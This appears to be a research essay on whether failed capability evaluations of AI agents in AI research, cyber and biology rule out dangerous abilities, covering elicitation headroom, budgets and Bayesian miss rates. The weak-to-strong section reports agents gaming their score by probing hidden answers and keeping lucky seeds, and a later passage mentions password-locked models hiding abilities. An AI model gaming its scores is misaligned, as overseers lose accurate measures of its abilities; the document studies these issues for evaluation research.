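Biology is harder to place because some tests of dangerous biological ability measure how well a model answers knowledge questions, while others measure whether access to a model helps people carry out laboratory work.

The closest evidence on knowledge questions comes from Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, although neither tests dangerous biology. Extra tokens helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam and hardly at all on HealthBench. Resubmitting helped on both. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they didn't. Someone trying to answer a question whose answer nobody has checked would be closer to the case without feedback.

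When a model helps someone with laboratory work, the result also depends on the person's skill, their equipment and how long their experiments take. Ten times as many tokens may not improve the result if the model's first answer was adequate and the person then made a mistake at the bench. Better elicitation could mean teaching people to ask better questions, or letting the model inspect photographs of a failed experiment. AISI's token curves don't measure these gains, so they aren't evidence that biology has less headroom than AI research.

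### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use the same recent models in every domain, because testing old models on AI research and new ones on cyber security would confuse progress between models with differences between domains. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with budget once it began to solve tasks. On the short cyber tasks, newer models almost always had steeper curves (a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date). The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. These differences may help explain why MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend in the gain per token over time, while AISI found that newer models gain more.

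The comparison also needs a common scale for performance. One option is human time, and another is Elo ratings, as in chess, with submissions competing in pairs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings for optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a score, as in much of research engineering. On one packing problem with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. A 264-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 82% of the time. After the agents had summarised their earlier context a few times, their ratings rose no faster than if they had made independent attempts and kept the best.

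Budgets also need a common unit. METR (2026) recommends using money and counting all costs, including the experiments an agent runs. A token count would miss most of the cost of some AI research. A 72-hour run of AIRA₂ on eight GPUs uses 576 GPU-hours, which comes to about $1,700 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, excluding tokens. AISI's average cyber run cost about $10, so doubling the budget would add far less expense there than for AIRA₂.

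METR also warns against mixing curves that track an agent's progress during one long run with curves built from separate runs with different limits. The results can differ because an agent that knows it has a week may plan differently from one that knows it has an hour. AISI's token curves come from progress within long runs, while GPT-4o's 24-hour and 100-hour results on MLE-bench come from separate runs.

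METR has begun to measure AI research in money. In METR (2026), its researchers compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They estimate that each further 1% improvement costs people very roughly $2,500 in labour. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget x at which agents still do at least as well as people:

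expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that agents and people reach by spending x, and sup is the upper end of the range of budgets that meet the condition. The Decoder reports that the best models' horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of total human effort on the contest. The tested models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not the newer GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The same measurement on a cyber task would at least allow a comparison in dollars, though the result would depend on the human experts' skill as well as the agents' headroom.

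Budgets should match what a real actor would spend. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. It rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that would fail anyway. An attacker who could try many targets might choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success, whereas an AI company could rationally spend far more on a single valuable research result.

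This difference in spending may be the best remaining argument for the second premise. Suppose an evaluator spends $100 on an attempt, while a criminal group could spend $10,000 and an AI company $10 million. The criminal group's budget is 6.6 doublings above the evaluator's, and the company's is 16.6. If each doubling added the same amount in both domains, the evaluator would miss two and a half times as much in AI research as in the criminal group's domain.

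But the gains would have to continue through all 16.6 doublings, and the NanoGPT results suggest that hiring human researchers would become better value for a company long before then. A government could also spend millions on a cyber operation. In that case, the headroom would depend less on the domain than on who is using the model and how much they are willing to spend.

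## Whether the gains carry over to open-ended research

The third premise is that extra effort improves agents' ability to automate AI research, including the parts where nobody has defined success in advance. An AI company's larger budget would not matter to the argument if it bought only faster kernels and higher places on a leaderboard. So far, extra time has helped agents a great deal on unsolved research problems that come with a score, but it has added little on the few problems that researchers have set them without one.

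### Why effort pays in research engineering

Feedback is probably the main reason the gains may not carry over to open-ended research. On most RE-Bench tasks, an agent can measure its performance as often as it likes, so it can test more ideas with each extra hour. In open-ended research, there may be no score, because no number shows whether a question is worth asking. The score may also arrive late, as when an idea has to be tested on a large model, or be misleading, because the agent is improving a proxy for the real goal. A misleading score does more harm as the budget grows, since the agent has more time to exploit the score's errors.

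Engineering improvements also accumulate. An agent can keep and build on the changes that make a program faster and discard the rest, losing only the time spent on them. In a research project, further work can undermine earlier results. In one of the experiments described below, an agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned the main claim of its paper. This made its conclusions more accurate but the paper harder to publish.

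Many engineering tasks have no fixed top score, since someone can nearly always make a program a little faster. HealthBench does have one, and extra tokens soon stopped helping there. Open-ended research has at least as much room for improvement as engineering, so this reason for the gains carries over, but an agent that can't tell whether it is making progress can make little use of that room.

Engineering work splits easily between parallel workers, because a central program can rank all their results by score. AIRA₂'s extra GPUs helped only when its workers shared results in this way. Without a score, somebody has to read every worker's research report and decide which to build on, so extra agents mostly create more reports to read.

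### An unsolved problem with a score

Anthropic's researchers have tested agents on problems that are unsolved but easy to score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

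PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score when trained without true labels, and C is the strong model's score when trained with them. If W were 60% and C were 80%, S would be 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

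The comparison is uneven. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. But the agents led with more than one method. The worst of the five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.62.

This problem had elicitation headroom in the same sense as the engineering benchmarks, because simple changes to the set-up affected how much the same model achieved. Agents that started without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction, the agents improved faster and finished with a higher score. In smaller development runs, agents did worse with a fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing than with no prescribed workflow, because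 the fixed workflow stopped them from trying a small experiment before a full one.

The score may also be misleading because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat inflated, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

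They tested two of the methods on datasets for checking mathematics and code. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to get a good enough signal out of the larger model and that the method itself may be sound. If so, weak elicitation explains the small gain.

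### Ten problems and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, dealt with some of these weaknesses. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each of which got about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model.

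The scoring made narrow tricks less rewarding. For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated what fraction of the possible improvement a method achieved, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that scored 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test questions.

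Scores rose steadily on all ten problems, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. However, this generalisation depended on the choice of benchmarks, and it did not occur when the agents optimised only one.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours for the task. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

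The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and had no chance to improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it also includes some luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The comparison is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas, because only the agents received feedback.

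Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results in 30 pairs of runs. This seems to conflict with the benefit of assigned directions in the earlier study. In the later study, the agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already have given them enough variety, and they also ran on a newer model.

In both studies, people had already done most of the open-ended work by choosing the problem, deciding what would count as solving it and building tests that were hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in such research to move from having and testing ideas to designing such tests. Extra effort helps agents once people have done this work, but neither study tests whether it helps agents do the work themselves.

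### When a score is not enough

Feedback doesn't guarantee that effort will improve results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. Each task includes the paper's data, its scoring code and the older methods used for comparison, but leaves out the paper's new method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones, and it could check its score at any time.

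An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best of the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt was on explaining a model's predictions about data that change over time. In that attempt, the agent also beat the removed method by an average of 7%, doing 27% better on one measure and 13% worse on another.

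Garikaparthi and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failures:

- **Budget.** They continued the best run on each task for another 12 hours with another $10. The results didn't improve. Progress had typically stopped after about nine hours, and the agent spent the extra time mostly on retries.
- **Ideas.** They gave the agent a short description of the removed method's central idea. On a task about processing materials-science text, this raised the score from 49% of the paper's result (the best of three ordinary attempts) to 83%. On a task about training agents to act in simulated worlds, the agent understood the idea, but its program never produced any data, and it scored 2%. None of the scores with a hint beat the older methods.
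- **Scaffold.** They ran other models in two commercial scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex did better, but the overall problems were similar.

They concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. But the budget test covers only one doubling, up to $20 of model use, so it can't show what a company could achieve with a budget like the weak-to-strong experiment's $18,000.

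Repeated attempts may also add less in open-ended research than in Kaggle competitions. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method the agent proposed used the same basic approach under a different name. Parallel work went badly too. When the researchers added a tool for running experiments side by side, one agent started three jobs, saw empty logs, cancelled them all after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero.

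### Shadow evaluations

By mid-2026, agents were much better at carrying out experiments, and their weaknesses in choosing experiments became easier to see. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked agents to write papers answering them. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

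One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The other was how to detect when changes in the data have reduced the accuracy of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and six days, including a one-day extension.

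The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in OpenClaw itself. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The human authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

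The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agent on the TabPFN question had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of traits and data hard to justify and thought the agent had chosen them after seeing the results.

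### What the extra day changed

Both agents finished within the original 120-hour deadline, but their own AI reviewer rated their papers below acceptance, and both listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the best the agents could do, so they gave them another 24 hours.

The agent on the personality question used the extension for one ambitious test of a new method, which took nine hours on three GPUs and failed. It recorded the failure and stopped. The agent on the TabPFN question submitted its final draft with two hours left, and its AI reviewer still recommended a weak rejection. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000.

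The human authors graded only the final papers, so nobody knows whether the extra day raised the scores slightly. It clearly didn't rescue either paper, partly because both projects had already gone wrong in the first day. The agent on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent on the TabPFN question rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and spent the remaining days documenting the negative result.

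Criticism didn't get the agents to change direction either. The AI reviewer in their own set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its reviews identified many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also consulted external AI reviewing tools, and both gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which recommended accepting early drafts. The agents forgot instructions as the runs went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

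To check whether the scaffold had caused the first agent's poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The scaffold now restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it started testing a candidate at scale. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contained no real advance. It found a dataset with real changes over time or place, though, while the first agent had mostly worked without such data.

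### Two papers and their reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. It consists of five runs on two questions: two pilot runs, the two main runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both questions called for original work at the level of a top conference, and agents may do better on more routine research. The reviewers had coauthored the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers.

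Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team acknowledges that this view could have affected how they designed the evaluation and interpreted the logs. To counter any bias, they recruited coauthors with other views and released the reviews and much of the underlying record so that others can check their interpretation. Their own summary of the work, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, adds that they would like opponents of their view to join the core team in future.

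These biases matter more for explaining a paper's flaws than for judging its quality. Most reviewers would object to a paper that claims something is impossible because a handful of signals failed. Whether its author lacked creativity, reasoned badly or clung to an early conclusion is much more open to interpretation, and the coauthors disagree about it.

### Newer models on ongoing projects

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests single steps within real projects. It contains 75 requests that researchers made to AI agents, each with the state of the project at the time, including abandoned drafts and failed attempts. A hidden checklist covers what the researcher asked for, as well as earlier decisions and methods that the new work has to follow.

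The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement in 66.2% of its runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%. Both met over 90% of the individual requirements. In 47 of its 76 failed runs, GPT-6.1-Sol missed only one or two.

The failures often involved requirements that were missing from the latest request. Three weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues graded only explicit deliverables and general professional standards. Their pass rates fell to between 28% and 40% when the grading also covered earlier decisions and constraints in the project's files. In one task, agents had to repair a program that had stopped training a model. Two attempts got the training running again, but one changed parts of the method that the project was supposed to follow. An agent that checked only whether the training ran would have judged both repairs successful.

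Designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest stages for every model. On average, models met all the requirements in 59% of design tasks, compared with 86% of tasks that involved preparing data and software. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a design task has about 6.5 requirements and a preparation task about two. But models passed 71% of coding tasks, which have slightly more requirements than design tasks.

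ARE-bench doesn't measure how scores change with the budget, and its tasks are much narrower than a whole paper, but it does suggest that newer models still have the problem. A second careful pass might catch one or two missed requirements out of fifteen, so these scores could have considerable headroom.

### Poor judgement as a limit of the model

On one reading, the agents in the shadow evaluations failed because the models lack the judgement that research requires, and more effort won't supply it. The unspent budgets support this, since an agent that stops with more than half its money left isn't short of resources. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that an agent made to spend its money still won't spend it well.

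The agents also had enough information, because their AI reviewers had told them what was wrong. That is more help than many human researchers get before submitting a paper. But the agents failed to abandon a weak design and start again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would have produced longer papers with the same central flaws.

Similar failures have appeared with other models and tasks. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym also committed early to one approach and kept adjusting it when the results were poor. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies the failures in 800 runs on 100 research tasks into 45 patterns. It traces them to one general weakness: agents don't reliably check their conclusions against their results, revise the ones that don't hold up, and question the path that led there. The study leaves open whether better coordination of agents could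 compensate for this weakness, and a claim about headroom depends on the answer.

### Poor judgement as weak elicitation

The other reading is that the same models would have made better decisions with a better set-up. Many of the failures were in tasks that a scaffold can take over, such as dividing up the budget, enforcing a period of exploration or starting again with a fresh context. A commenter on the summary at AI as Normal Technology made this point, arguing that the evaluation measured the model and its scaffold together.

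Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early in pilot runs, so they told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but they let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. A scaffold could enforce the 48 hours automatically. In the weak-to-strong experiment, giving each agent a different direction kept them from converging on the same few ideas.

The shadow evaluations also left most forms of elicitation untried. Each question had one main run, so nobody could choose the best of several papers, and nobody trained the model further. Raising the amount of reasoning did help, as pilot runs without the increase produced papers too poor to send to the human authors. A bug in OpenClaw reset the agents' sessions 14 times on one question and five times on the other, losing some of their context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much,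 since both papers failed in the same way.

They tried once to improve the scaffold automatically, by giving Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, the records of the pilot runs and asking it to fix the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the fundamental problems remained. This is some evidence against an easy fix, but it tests one model's ability to design scaffolds, not what a skilled engineering team could do in three months.

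There is much stronger evidence against gains from extra hours than against gains from elicitation in general. ResearchGym and the shadow evaluations both tested extra time directly and found no clear benefit, but they tested better scaffolds only lightly and never tested choosing among many complete projects. The PaperBench results suggest that this gap could matter, because extra hours added little to o1's score, while new prompts and a ban on stopping nearly doubled it.

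### Experiments that could separate the two readings

The most direct experiment would keep the model and the research question fixed and change who makes the key decisions. In one version, the agent would decide for itself when to drop a hypothesis. In another, the scaffold would force a larger experiment or a fresh start, using rules that contain no knowledge of the topic. In a third, a human expert would give advice on that question. If the general rules helped about as much as the expert, the model already had the ability and needed a better set-up. If only the expert's advice helped, it would be hard to call the missing judgement headroom. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test both newer models and better scaffolds, but changing both in the same run won't show whether the earlier model already had the ability.

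Another test would be to have ten agents work on the same question from different starting points and an AI reviewer choose the best paper. At $3,000 each, the model use would cost up to $30,000, a trivial amount for a large laboratory. The selection gap makes this test difficult, because nobody knows how good the AI reviewers are. The agents' own reviewer rejected both papers, but that doesn't show it can tell good papers from bad ones. An inexpensive first check would be to give the AI reviewers the human authors' own papers without saying who wrote them.

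The human authors could also grade drafts from several points in a run, in random order and without knowing which came later. This would produce a capability curve, which open-ended research currently lacks. If the curve rose between the second and sixth days, that would undermine the claim that time doesn't help, even if every draft fell short of the publication standard.

Further training could be the most informative test, but also the hardest to interpret. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a few good decisions to abandon or redesign a project, then test it on unrelated questions. With password-locked models, a few demonstrations are often enough to recover a hidden ability. If equally few examples of research decisions produced a large improvement, that would suggest the model already had the judgement. If it needed thousands of complete projects, that would suggest the training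 had taught it something new. Examples of abandoned work are scarce because researchers mostly publish their successes. Automated researchers could provide more, because they record every dead end by default, as Wen and colleagues point out.

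## What a negative result can rule out

An evaluator who sees an agent fail a test of AI research can't conclude straight away that the system is unable to automate AI research. The full argument is:

1. A system that could automate AI research would pass this test if it had a good enough set-up and budget.
2. The evaluator gave the system a good enough set-up and budget.
3. The system failed.
4. Therefore it can't automate AI research.

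The evaluator observes only the failure. The argument also assumes that a capable system would pass, which depends on the choice of tasks, and that the set-up was good enough, which depends on elicitation. Headroom undermines the second assumption. Suppose an evaluator had set the danger level on PaperBench at 20%. o1 scored 13.2% in the original scaffold and 24.4% in the new one, so an evaluator who ran only the original would have measured its score accurately but wrongly concluded that o1 could not reach the danger level.

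### How far a failure should lower the estimate

A failure is still evidence, and its strength depends mostly on how often a capable system would fail the same test. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can automate AI research, and that an incapable system fails the test 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are capable and 800 are not, and 784 of the incapable ones fail.

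If capable systems fail 60% of the time because their budget is too small, 120 of the 200 capable systems fail. In total 904 systems fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is capable from 20% to only about 13%. If capable systems fail just 10% of the time, 20 of the 804 failing systems are capable, and the probability falls to about 2.5%.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(capable | failed) = p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × s]

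Here p is the starting chance, m is the miss rate (how often a capable system fails), and s is how often an incapable system fails. The table keeps s at 98%.

| Miss rate | Result when starting at 20% | Result when starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.7% | 47.9% |
| 60% | 13.3% | 38.0% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 23.4% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

For a negative result to lower the probability that a system has the ability from 20% to 1%, the test's miss rate must be below 4%. If the starting probability is 50%, the miss rate must be below 1%. The 98% failure rate among incapable systems matters much less. If it were only 80%, the 13% probability after a negative result would rise to 16%. A very demanding test, which weak systems almost never pass, can therefore be excellent for confirming an ability but poor for ruling it out.

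Ten failures aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one that a system lacks a capability. If each test gave a capable system an independent 40% chance of passing, ten failures in a row would reduce an initial 20% probability that the system is capable to about 0.2%. But if the same time limit cuts off the run on every task, a capable system that fails once will keep failing, and the probability stays near 13%, where it was after the first failure.

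Headroom in points can be converted into a miss rate, the chance that a capable system scores below the danger level. Suppose the danger level is 60 points, and a capable system averages 70 with full elicitation. If its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, it scores below 60 about 11% of the time. If a weak scaffold lowers its average by 12 points, to 58, it scores below 60 about 60% of the time. Twelve points is close to o1's gain on PaperBench.

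An evaluator who suspects 12 points of headroom could lower the danger level to 48, which would bring the miss rate back to 11% but cause more false alarms. If 2% of incapable systems passed at 60 points, about 29% would pass at 48, assuming their scores vary by the same amount.

### What a developer could spend

Developers' own tests are small compared with their resources. For biology tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic typically allowed the model either two hours and a million tokens, or 24 hours and two million. AISI's round figure for a task that takes a human a week is billions of tokens. If that figure holds outside cyber and software tasks, the larger allowance might be a thousand times too small for a task of that length. Anthropic warns that time-limited tests may miss some of the risk, and calls drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness "challenging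 and error-prone" even for experts.

Anthropic's threshold implies a much larger budget. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. Anthropic's experiment on alignment failures used hourly rates of $150 for a researcher and about $4 for an agent. At those rates, five times a researcher's pay would buy nearly 190 agents, or about 7.5 doublings above one agent, before counting the cost of experiments.

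A developer can also run far more than 190 agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. That many agents would accumulate the 800 agent-hours of the weak-to-strong experiment in under two minutes. They would reach six days of single-agent work, the length of each main run in the shadow evaluations, in about 17 seconds.

These comparisons exaggerate what a developer could add to a single project. The 30,000 agents presumably worked on many unrelated jobs, and agents can't finish a task in 17 seconds if it has to wait for a model to train. Doubling AIRA₂'s GPUs from four to eight produced no measurable gain. The ratio of budgets shows how far a developer could exceed the test's budget, but only a capability curve can show how much the larger budget would achieve.

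Outside evaluators may also be testing a different model from the one a company uses for its own research. Toner and colleagues note that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Even perfect elicitation of a public model wouldn't show what those unreleased models could do.

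### What a flat curve supports

An evaluator can answer much of this by raising the budget until the score stops improving. If doubling the budget several times doesn't raise the score, lack of budget is unlikely to explain the failure, and the miss rate in the example could be much closer to 10% than 60%. The evaluator has to go well past the point where the score levels off, but doesn't need to match a developer's spending.

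AISI is trying to turn this idea into a standard by defining "minimum informative budgets". It increases the budget and checks whether the model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising. If reach is still rising, a failure may only show that the run was too short. AISI also reports reliability at each budget, because a task counts as within reach even if the model solves it only once in ten attempts. Even the minimum budget could be expensive for long research projects, so AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

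Showing that a curve is flat takes many runs. On MLE-bench, a single run's medal rate typically varies by about four points. If an evaluator makes one run at each of two budgets and gets identical scores, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so the evaluator could easily miss a large real gain. With 16 runs at each budget, the margin shrinks to about three points, but the evaluation costs 16 times as much.

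Even a precisely measured plateau shows the ceiling only for the set-up tested. Anthropic's protein-design trial with Opus 5 shows how hard a plateau can be to interpret. The task was to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign and design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal. The other delivered no designs and produced no output for its last eight hours.

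Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's shorter biology tests, but on the longer task it kept getting stuck checking its own work, a weakness that hadn't shown up in the shorter tests. Anthropic reasonably treats this as a limitation of the model. But a scaffold that cut off the checking after an hour might have recovered some of the missing designs, and three runs in total are too few to tell.

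Early stopping may now lower strong models' scores less than it lowered o1's. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Anthropic told Opus 5 to keep going whenever it stopped before achieving a full exploit. Its average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities the test checks for. The same instruction could produce a larger gain on AI research tasks.

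### Failing at a necessary step

An evaluator may only need to test one ability rather than a whole research project. If automating research requires that ability, a system that lacks it can't do the job, however strong it is elsewhere. An evaluator could also run an hour-long task hundreds of times in several scaffolds for less than the cost of one month-long project, which would leave very little chance of missing the ability if the system has it.

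Anthropic used to rely on this reasoning. If a model failed its suite of "rule-out" tasks, such as speeding up kernels and training small models, the company was confident that the model lacked abilities needed to meaningfully accelerate research. But Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two tasks. Anthropic still publishes the results for comparison, but no longer uses them to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

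The remaining failures aren't convincing evidence of a missing ability. On the hard version of a forecasting task, Opus 5 had an error of 5.68, above the 5.3 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. The older Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had both met that threshold, with errors of 4.78 and 4.51. Opus 5 is stronger than Opus 4.7 on most tests, so its failure here is probably due more to this task, or to luck, than to its ability to do research. AISI has found such reversals to be common, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

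Better elicitation might have warned Anthropic earlier that the suite would stop being useful. By July 2026, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had reached 431-fold and 449-fold speed-ups on the kernel task in the standard scaffold, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 had reached in the experimental scaffold in February.

Research judgement is now the best candidate for a necessary step that models fail, and the shadow evaluations support this. But only full automation requires judgement. METR points out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

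A simple formula shows how much. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − a) + a/k]

If AI did 60% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about 2.2 times as fast, even if AI didn't help with the other 40%. If AI did 80% of the work, research would go about 3.6 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the work limits progress. If researchers mostly wait for scarce chips, the gain would be smaller.

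*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes the same objection to tests of autonomous research. A laboratory can speed up its work in easier ways than automating the whole process, so the agents' independent performance is a poor guide to how quickly the laboratory is accelerating. The "nothing" in the title is too strong, since an agent that could run whole projects would clearly speed things up. But a failure in judgement can rule out Anthropic's first condition, full substitution, without ruling out the second, dramatic acceleration.

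### The developer's own use as a test

The concern about headroom is that someone with more resources could get more out of the model than the evaluator did. In AI research, that someone is most likely the developer, which already uses the model every day. Its engineers have their own code, large computing budgets, weeks of practice and a strong commercial reason to find out what the model can do. If the model could replace them, they would probably notice. An ability that even they can't elicit poses little immediate danger, because nobody else is likely to do better.

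Anthropic's decision on Opus 5 rests mainly on this argument. The company used the model extensively before release and concluded that it wasn't close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, and observed that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement. No benchmark tests a model under such realistic conditions, so this is the best of the replies. Its weakness is that outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

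Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 shows how such an account can go wrong. METR reviewed the original questions and found that the lowest answer on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 20% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. A unanimous "unlikely" would therefore be compatible with the 20% that the evaluator in the example started with.

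Respondents could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether to rule out a higher safety level. METR thinks this could have made them more likely to give reassuring answers. It also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, and especially that they can estimate what the best elicitation could achieve with a model they have barely used. According to METR's original review, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no".

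METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It relied largely on evidence from outside the survey, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. By then, many thousands of users had tried to get work out of Opus 4.6, a form of elicitation that no laboratory can match. But the evidence from public use became available only after the release.

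Daily use is also limited because it only tests what a company lets its agents do. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, so the system's daily use doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI let its agents set them for six months.

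Measures of acceleration avoid this problem because they track the actual pace of progress, but they are slow to show a change. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July 2026, an average rise of about 15 points a year. If the pace then doubled, the extra progress after three months would be less than four points. Opus 5's score alone has a margin of error of four to five points on either side, so a company's progress could run at double the earlier pace for months before the index clearly showed it.

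### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

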